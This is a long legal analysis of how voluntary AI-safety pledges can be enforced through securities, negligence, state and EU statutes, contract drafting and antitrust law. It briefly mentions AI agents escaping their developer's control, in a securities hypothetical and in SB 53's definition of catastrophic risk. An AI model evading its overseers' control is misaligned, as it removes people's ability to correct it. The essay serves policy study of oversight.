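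A promise to hire an auditor is a statement about the future, and American law often protects such statements if the company adds meaningful warnings, but not in an initial public offering. Buyers in an offering can also sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares, without proving that it meant to deceive them. But Anthropic and SpaceX had completed their offerings before they agreed to the December deadlines, so anyone suing over those deadlines would normally have to sue under Rule 10b-5.

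Warnings don't protect a company that describes an existing problem as a mere possibility. The Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue in *In re Alphabet* (2021) because Alphabet had warned about general privacy risks without disclosing a flaw it had already found in its social network. A developer would face the same argument if it warned that its agents "could" escape when it knew they already had.

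Investors must also show that they lost money. A developer that secretly skipped an audit might release a profitable model sooner and see its shares rise. Shareholders would have a claim only if the price fell when the omission became public.

### When a pledge helps to show what reasonable care requires

People injured by a model they never used have the weakest contract claims, and consumer and securities law may not help them either. To win a negligence claim, they have to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and that its carelessness caused their injury, but not that it made a promise.

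Pledges are relevant because courts often compare a defendant with others in the same business. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* how a pledge could help set the standard. If developers consistently take a precaution against a known risk and experts think it sensible, it can become good industry practice even if some companies don't take it. A claimant can then use that practice to show what a careful developer would have done.

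In the New York case *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when the glass door of his bathtub shattered. He produced evidence that landlords had commonly used safety glass for such doors since at least the early 1950s. The Court of Appeals held that the jury could consider this practice but also had to decide whether it was reasonable and whether the landlord had acted reasonably in all the circumstances.

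Common practice is only evidence of what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the forecasts that would have sent them into port. The tugs' owner argued that tugs did not generally carry radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

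If all six signatories hired external auditors and a seventh developer released an unaudited model that injured someone, the claimant could argue that careful developers use auditors, even though the seventh never signed the Accord. The seventh could reply that the practice of six companies under political pressure doesn't show what the whole industry considers sensible. That reply would be weaker if the audits had found serious faults that internal teams had missed.

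The Accord could also help a careless signatory. If all six gave their auditors very narrow briefs, each could claim to have done what its competitors did. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to reject that defence.

A developer's breach of its own safety framework is also useful evidence of carelessness, but does not prove it. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle sued and cited the store's employee manual. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the jury could consider the manual but could not treat it as the legal standard, because a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires. The court did not want to discourage companies from doing so. A developer that promised to stop at a very low level of risk could likewise argue that its promise was stricter than the law.

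Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't prove that a company was careless by showing that it improved its safety after the accident. Hugging Face therefore couldn't rely on OpenAI's decision to hire an auditor in December to show that OpenAI had been careless in July. Someone injured in 2027 could cite that decision because it came before their injury.

The lack of an agreed standard is less of an obstacle in negligence than in contract. A jury can decide what reasonable care required without a common threshold, because it is judging the developer's conduct rather than completing an agreement between companies. But nobody can know for certain what reasonable care required until after the injury, so negligence is a poor substitute for a standard agreed in advance.

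The claimant must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. In the earlier example, criminals used Lab B's model to shut down a group of hospitals. Lab B would blame the criminals and argue that they could have used another model. The hospitals would also have trouble recovering lost income, because the California Supreme Court refused in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a huge gas leak. A patient injured when the equipment stopped working would not face that objection.

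### How the clauses compare

The table assumes that a developer fails to do what each clause describes.

| Pledge clause | Misleading customers | Misleading investors | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026** (the Accord's deadlines) | Strong if the developer falsely claims to have hired one; weaker if it simply misses the date | Possible if it lied and the share price fell when the truth came out | Useful evidence if auditing becomes common and a proper audit would have prevented the injury |
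| **Red-team new models** (White House, 2023) | Good if it did no testing; poor if the dispute is about how much | Good if it published false test results | Probably the most useful clause, because testing is already widespread |
| **Do not deploy a model above its own threshold** (Seoul) | Good if it hid a clear breach of a published threshold | Good if it denied the breach | Evidence that it knew of the danger, but its threshold is not the legal standard |
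| **Meet to write updated safety standards** (the Accord) | Weak, unless it never meant to attend | Weak, because the promise is vague and unlikely to affect the share price | Weak until the meetings produce a standard that developers follow |
| **Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges** (White House, 2023) | Almost none, because it is too vague | Almost none, because it is an aspiration | None, because it describes no precaution |

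## Laws that make developers write and keep their own standards

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own thresholds, with penalties for companies that don't. Most of the obstacles to a contract claim don't apply to these laws. Because the duty comes from a statute, nobody has to prove that a company meant to be bound or received anything in return. A company also can't avoid the duty by putting off setting its thresholds, because failing to publish the required document is itself a violation.

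The European Union goes further by imposing its own duties on developers and offering a detailed code they can follow to show that they comply.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. The Act requires major developers to publish safety frameworks. In the opening findings, the legislators acknowledge that these developers already did so voluntarily, but say that some did not report consistently or fully enough.

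Its main duties fall on any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the computing total. All six signatories of the Accord meet the revenue threshold, although it is less clear whether Nvidia has trained a model that large.

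The developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. adopting national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices";
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
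5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. responding to serious incidents;
9. making sure that staff follow these procedures;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

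The Act's most important requirement for enforcing a pledge is that a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, because a company that departs from its own framework violates the Act. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so outsiders can sometimes compare the results with the threshold.

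The Act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the law on deception, this rule applies even if no customer was misled.

A developer may change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General would argue that the company must comply with the old version until it publishes the new one. That is the better reading, because a literal one would let a company raise a threshold, release a model above the old threshold the next day and tell the public three weeks later, and nobody could then rely on a published framework. Even on the better reading, a company could publish the change an hour before the release. Nobody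 has to approve its reasons, though giving false ones would break the Act.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Most of the evidence will be inside the company, so the Act protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation.

Customers might try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading claims and also business practices that break some other law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim based on violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that statute. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the Attorney General but preserves existing remedies, so a customer could at least argue that a developer that violates SB 53 also violates the Unfair Competition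 Law.

Developers can also choose which of their promises to make subject to the Act. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not violate the Act's duty to comply.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Much of the final text copies California's law, including the revenue and computing power thresholds, the ten subjects and the 30-day rule.

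The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Private claimants cannot sue over violations under the Act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write further rules.

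The legislators also removed the two strongest parts of the original Act, which would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and banned them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley notes that the original penalties were ten times higher. The Accord's signatories have promised President Trump an external auditor, which neither New York nor California requires.

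### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

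These duties are binding but lack detail. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice to supply it. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, gives it to the Commission's AI Office, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

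A company must comply with the Act whether or not it signs the code, but signing changes how it proves compliance. The Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Article 101 supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

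Providers would have owed the duties in the Act even if the experts had never finished the code or every company had refused to sign it. The Accord's promise of future standards is so hard to enforce because it has no such fallback. If the signatories fail to agree on standards, they owe nothing in place of those standards.

Of the six companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole European code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright another way. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was going in the wrong direction on AI (Kroet 2025). Nvidia is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

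The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that breaks its duties or ignores such a request, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

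Under Article 93, if a provider offers to take particular safety measures while discussing a systemic risk with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer binding by formal decision. The company's voluntary promise then becomes a legal duty, even without the consideration that a contract may require.

### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has signed both the Accord and the whole European code. As in the earlier example, its published framework limits its models to completing 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 27 per cent. The developer leaves the framework unchanged, releases the model in the United States and Europe, and earns $100 million from it in the first month.

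| | California, under SB 53 | European Union | The Accord alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can act?** | The Attorney General | The European Commission | The company's own board |
| **What must they show?** | That the company departed from its framework | That it failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk properly | Nothing specific, because the Accord contains no threshold |
| **What is the largest fine?** | $1 million per violation | $600 million | None |
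| **Can they stop the release?** | Not under SB 53 itself | They can restrict or withdraw the model | Only if the board chooses to |

The Californian case is the easiest to prove, because the Attorney General needs only the threshold and the test result. If the company also falsely claimed in its release report that it had followed its framework, that would be a second violation. But the two penalties would total at most $2 million, or 2 per cent of the first month's revenue, so a company that cared only about money would still release the model.

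The Commission has more to prove, because breaking the code does not automatically break the Act. The developer could argue that other safeguards had made the model safe enough, but it would have trouble explaining why 27 per cent was harmless when it had chosen 20 per cent itself. If Meta had released the model, the Commission could not accuse it of breaking the code, which Meta never signed, but could still use Meta's published threshold as evidence.

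Under the Accord, the internal team or the auditor might notice that the company's controls had failed and report this to the board committee. The published accounts of the Accord mention no duty on the committee to withdraw the model, and no power for anyone else to penalise the company if the committee doesn't act. An outsider would have to rely on the law of deception or negligence.

If the company raised its threshold to 30 per cent on the morning of the release and published an honest justification, it would probably comply with SB 53. The new threshold would help it much less in Europe, where the duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on the threshold a company sets.

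### What the laws leave open

California and New York require a developer to keep to its own threshold but set no minimum standard for that threshold. If a rival had set its threshold at 60 per cent, it could have released the same model at 27 per cent without violating either Act. These laws therefore penalise the more cautious company for breaking a promise that the less cautious one never made. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend high thresholds and vague wording.

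Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove. An Attorney General would have nearly as much trouble as a private claimant showing that a company's safeguards were not "sufficient".

The state laws require developers to report serious incidents, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and tell the truth about those assessments, whatever their frameworks contain. None of these duties limits how dangerous a model can be. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk comes closer to such a limit, but the Act does not set a numerical level of acceptable risk, and signatories of the code choose their own criteria.

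None of these laws requires a developer to agree on a standard with its rivals, but the first of the ten subjects could give some legal force to a standard they do agree on. If the Accord's signatories eventually agreed on a common test for biological risk, each would have to explain in its Californian framework how it approaches adopting industry-consensus best practices, which would probably include that test. A company could explain that it doesn't use the test. But if it wrote that it would use the test and then didn't, the Attorney General could penalise it, even though the other five companies could not sue it under the Accord.

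This works only if the companies' meetings produce a standard. If they don't, the state laws put nothing in its place.

### Attempts to displace the state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a statute. A president can't do so by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 also gives way to federal law, and to a developer's contract with a federal body if the two strictly conflict.

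Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes several other ways the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

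In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invited comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

None of this has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but pressure can lead a state to change its law. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which covered a wider range of AI uses than those two laws. Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits.

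Congress has come closer to overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

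The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the administration's proposals but covers the same subjects as SB 53. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, however, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the two representatives are rewriting the bill along those lines before Democrats take control of the House in January.

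If Congress adopted that version, developers would have to meet a federal minimum, and California could keep any stricter rules. Developers and the state would probably argue in court over which rules count as stricter. California's law, for example, gives developers longer to report incidents than New York's final RAISE Act does, but it also protects whistleblowers, which the RAISE Act does not.

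### The bill blocked on the day of the Accord

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also have overridden state AI laws. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The wider talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

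On 29 September, a few hours before the White House published the Accord, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would write enforceable technical standards, and developers would have to give it access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

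Warner had asked for unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to block the bill, and the result doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

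Warner's bill and the Accord both depend on safety standards that nobody has yet written. Unlike the Accord, the bill would have let the board write them even if the companies disagreed.

### Should Congress codify the Accord?

One argument for leaving the Accord voluntary is that companies can act faster than Congress. They signed it while the Senate's talks were stalled, and they can change their methods as fast as their models change. If Congress had written an early version of Anthropic's safety policy into a statute, companies might still be running tests that their designers had abandoned. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Cruz also warned against legislating hastily during a race with China.

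Supporters of a voluntary Accord could also point to New York, where legislators removed the audit before it became a legal duty. Companies may promise less if a law enforces their promises and penalises them for falling short.

These arguments are stronger against a statute full of technical tests than against a simple duty. The duty to hire an independent auditor will not go out of date when a new model appears. Companies and legislators can weaken a law through negotiation, as happened in New York, but a strong voluntary promise is not much better than a weakened law if the company drops the promise when it becomes expensive.

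That risk is the main argument for writing the Accord into law. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would put safety before profit. A statute would also cover developers that never signed the Accord. This matters even to companies that want to keep their word. Anthropic, for example, gave up its broader promise to pause partly because its rivals might not stop.

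Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, suggested something in between, in which the industry would work out rules to operate under and companies would then get some sort of certification. This would use developers' expertise, but someone would still have to decide what happens if they can't agree on the rules.

Codifying the Accord word for word would make the four layers compulsory. This would help because a regulator could then penalise a company that had no auditor. But the auditor's brief could still be narrow, and the six companies could hold the meetings the law required and never agree on a standard. To change that, Congress would have to set a minimum standard itself or choose who sets one when the companies fail to.

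## How to write a joint pledge that a court could enforce

AI developers could bind themselves by contract without waiting for Congress, even before anyone knows the right threshold. The contract would need an interim limit and someone with the power to replace it if the developers can't agree on a better one. Drafting it takes eight steps.

### 1. Say that the pledge is a contract

One sentence is enough to show that the companies mean to be bound, such as "The parties intend this agreement to be legally binding." Leaving it out might make signatures easier to collect, and the companies could then rely on the English presumption that business agreements are meant to be binding. But a judge who knew how people had described the Accord could easily take another joint safety pledge for a political gesture.

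The companies could also make only some clauses binding, as long as they list those clauses by number. This would let them keep their broader hopes in the same document. Each company that trains models should sign for itself, through someone its board has authorised. Otherwise, it may later say that only its parent company made the promise.

### 2. Record what each company gives

The simplest wording is that each company makes its promises in return for the others'. That answers the objection that the signatories made parallel promises with no exchange. If each company also pays into a common fund, it will have trouble claiming later that it signed only for show.

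Under English law, companies can also use a deed, a formal document that binds without consideration. But English judges don't normally grant an injunction to someone who gave nothing for a promise, so a deed alone might leave the claimant with only damages. Many American states no longer give sealed documents any special force. Exchanging promises and money is therefore safer, even if the companies also use a deed.

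### 3. Fix a threshold that applies from the first day

A default threshold gives a court something to enforce if the companies fail to agree on one. If the default is strict, a company with a powerful model nearly ready also has a reason to propose a better threshold rather than stall, as it could under a lenient default.

Companies that can't agree on a numerical threshold could adopt the strictest one that any of them has already published. They should copy it into the contract when they sign, because otherwise the company that wrote it could loosen everyone's limit by revising its own framework.

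### 4. Name the standard for replacing it

The companies can define danger by a test score or in words. Anyone with the results can check a score, but a developer can train its model to do well on the test, and the test may soon be out of date. A description such as "would let an amateur shut down a hospital's computers" lasts longer, but someone has to interpret it. A sensible contract uses a score as the default and a description to guide whoever later replaces that score. The description also protects the decider from the complaint that it had no standard to apply.

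### 5. Name someone who decides if talks fail by a date

The companies could decide by majority vote, but the less careful ones might outvote the rest, or several might set a limit that hurts one rival. An industry body has a similar weakness because its members are the companies themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which developers share safety information. The Forum could host the talks, but its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

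A government institute is more independent of the companies but more exposed to politics. A panel of outside experts avoids both problems if a neutral body appoints it. The International Chamber of Commerce, for example, appoints experts for parties who can't agree on one. Naming the appointing body in the pledge avoids a dispute like the one in *Sudbrook*. The default should stay in force if the panel is late.

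### 6. Choose the governing law and the forum

Promises to negotiate are easier to enforce under New York law, and a state statute lets parties with no connection to New York choose its law if their transaction is worth at least $250,000. Agreed sums are easier to enforce under English law, which is probably the better choice here because a default and a panel make the negotiations less important.

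Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention on arbitration. But arbitration is usually private, so if the companies want customers and governments to learn who broke the pledge, they should agree to publish the result.

### 7. Say who may enforce it

Rivals may overlook each other's breaches, because each may want the same favour later, so someone else should also be able to sue. Few companies would give that right to every customer, because that would create millions of possible claimants. A reasonable compromise is for a testing body or non-profit to sign the contract as a party. The companies then also couldn't weaken the contract without that body's consent.

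### 8. Agree a sum, and keep the right to an injunction

A rival that sues over a broken safety promise may prove only a few million dollars of loss. To avoid this, the companies can agree in advance on the damages for a breach, but judges refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty.

When a contract sets the sum owed for a breach, New York judges ask whether the loss was hard to estimate and whether the sum is in reasonable proportion to the probable loss (*Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd*, 1977). An AI safety pledge can easily meet the first test, but the second is harder because most of the danger falls on people who never signed the pledge.

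English judges take a broader view. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed by nearly an hour in a free car park and challenged the £85 charge. The company had lost nothing, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. A sum fails only if it is out of all proportion to that interest. Signatories plainly have a legitimate interest in keeping a dangerous model off the market. They should still charge much less for a late report than for a dangerous release, since a heavy charge for a trivial breach is open to challenge as disproportionate.

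An injunction matters more than money if the model is still available. Judges are more willing to forbid something than to supervise an activity. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open, but English judges have long enforced clear promises not to do something specific. A pledge that developers "will not release" a model is therefore better worded than one that they "will manage" it "responsibly".

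The contract should also state that money would not be an adequate remedy. In *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012), Delaware's highest court relied on such a statement when it upheld an order delaying a takeover bid for four months. Other courts may treat the statement only as evidence. The contract should add that paying the agreed sum doesn't entitle a developer to keep breaching it.

### One promise, written twice

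Suppose that three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign this pledge early in 2027:

> The companies are committed to agreeing thresholds for severe cyber risk as the science develops, and will not release models that exceed them.

Their lawyers could have written this instead, with the Model Safety Institute, the invented body from an earlier example, as the fourth party:

> 1. This contract is legally binding. Each company makes its promises in return for the others' and pays $20 million into a fund held by the Institute, which will test the companies' models.
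> 2. From 1 March 2027, no company will release a model that, with its safeguards on, takes control of more than 10 of the Institute's 100 test networks. A model the Institute has not tested counts as over the limit.
> 3. The companies and the Institute may agree a new limit by 30 September 2027. If they do not, three experts appointed by the International Chamber of Commerce will set one by 31 December 2027, at the level where a model would let a person without specialist training shut down a hospital's computers. The limit in clause 2 applies until a new one takes effect.
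> 4. A company that breaks the limit will pay the fund $4 million for each day the model is available, for up to 90 days. Money is not an adequate remedy, and any party may also seek an injunction.
> 5. A company may leave on six months' notice and must obey the limit until the notice ends. The contract ends on 28 February 2029.
> 6. English law governs. Claims for money go to arbitration in London, with published awards. Claims for an injunction go to the courts where the company is based.

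On 14 June 2027, after two fruitless meetings, Birch announces that it is leaving. On 1 July it releases a new model, which the Institute has never seen and which earns $100 million a month.

Under the first version, Birch has not exceeded any threshold, because none exists. An English judge would call the rest an agreement to agree. An American judge might find a duty to negotiate in good faith, but Birch attended both meetings and explained its objections. Even if its emails proved bad faith, Alder would probably recover only what it spent on the talks, and the model would stay on sale.

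Under the second version, Birch's notice runs until 14 December. The model is untested, so it counts as over the limit, and Alder has to prove little more than the release date. Alder and the Institute ask a federal judge in California, where Birch is based, for an order before trial. They must show that they are likely to win and to suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour them. Birch says that its model is safe, but they can reply that Birch could have had it tested.

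The judge may also make the claimants put up security to cover Birch's lost sales in case the order turns out to be wrong. Two months' lost revenue would be $200 million, and the fund holds only $60 million. Judges have some freedom over the amount, but a small non-profit couldn't safely bring this claim without a rich co-claimant.

Suppose the judge grants the order and Birch withdraws the model on 12 July. Birch owes $48 million for twelve days, during which it earned about $40 million. The Institute then tests the model, which takes control of 17 networks. Birch improves its safeguards, reduces the number to 8 and lawfully releases the model again in September.

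If the judge refuses the order, the contract deters Birch less, because the agreed sum stops growing at $360 million after 90 days, while the model would earn about $550 million by the end of the notice period. A higher cap would be a stronger deterrent, but Birch could more easily challenge it as a penalty.

### Why Birch might still win

Birch's best defence is that the contract is an illegal agreement between competitors. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a company resist a contract claim by arguing that antitrust law forbade what it had promised. Choosing English law wouldn't remove that defence, because American antitrust law covers agreements that affect American customers.

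Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. They assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

An agreement to limit output is normally illegal per se. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a joint pause in AI development that way. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and the others stop work on similar models. Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause run little antitrust risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most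 risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test still holds back another's model.

Felstead points out that what makes a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for leaving, also proves that the competitors agreed to it. Most of the eight drafting steps also create such proof.

The companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, because a disaster could harm people who never bought the product, but the companies' lawyers couldn't guarantee that outcome.

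Clause 2 is easier to defend than a pause. It sets no release dates, Birch may sell as many models as it likes once its safeguards work, and one company's failed test doesn't stop the others. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November have part of this advantage, since a lab could go beyond a limit by showing adequate safeguards. A promise to release nothing for 90 days is simpler to enforce in contract law but looks much more like a limit on output.

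A president's signature wouldn't protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement that breaks this rule is void. Companies can avoid this by proving that their agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

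In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because customers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers may therefore have a defence under competition law if they agree on a minimum level of safety, but they would be at serious risk of a fine if they agreed not to exceed it.

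### The usual defence of joint standards

Competitors often write technical standards together. American judges usually assess these standards under the rule of reason, but the process has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed an association's meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of a safety code. The Supreme Court upheld a finding against one of the companies. Developers should therefore let outside experts and smaller rivals take part, publish their reasons and keep prices and release plans out of the discussion.

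The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that the Act requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so joint work on a test would fit the Act better than a joint promise to withhold models that fail the test.

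The Commission's guidelines raise the same difficulty. They treat an open, transparent standard as normally harmless if companies have no obligation to comply with it, but a binding pledge is meant to create that obligation.

A cautious drafter could have the Institute write the standard and sign a separate contract with each company. Only the Institute, not Alder, could then sue Birch. This would reduce the companies' antitrust risk but not eliminate it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors who had each accepted the same terms from a cinema chain, knowing that the others had received them too.

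### The exemption that AI companies wanted

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Altman welcomed common federal rules but said companies needn't wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting established companies from new competitors.

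Ferguson, the FTC's chair, made much the same objection on 15 September. He stressed that he was giving his personal opinion, and said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulations could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. His objection is weaker against a contract that any developer may join and that asks for no new regulation, though expensive testing could still burden small companies.

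Three days later, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that customers will get less for their subscriptions. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed contract with a daily charge for breaking it would give such claimants much stronger evidence.

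Congress doesn't seem likely to pass an antitrust exemption soon. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse.

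Guidance from the enforcement agencies has wider support than an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and several wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticizes the withdrawal for removing useful "safety zones". Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines.

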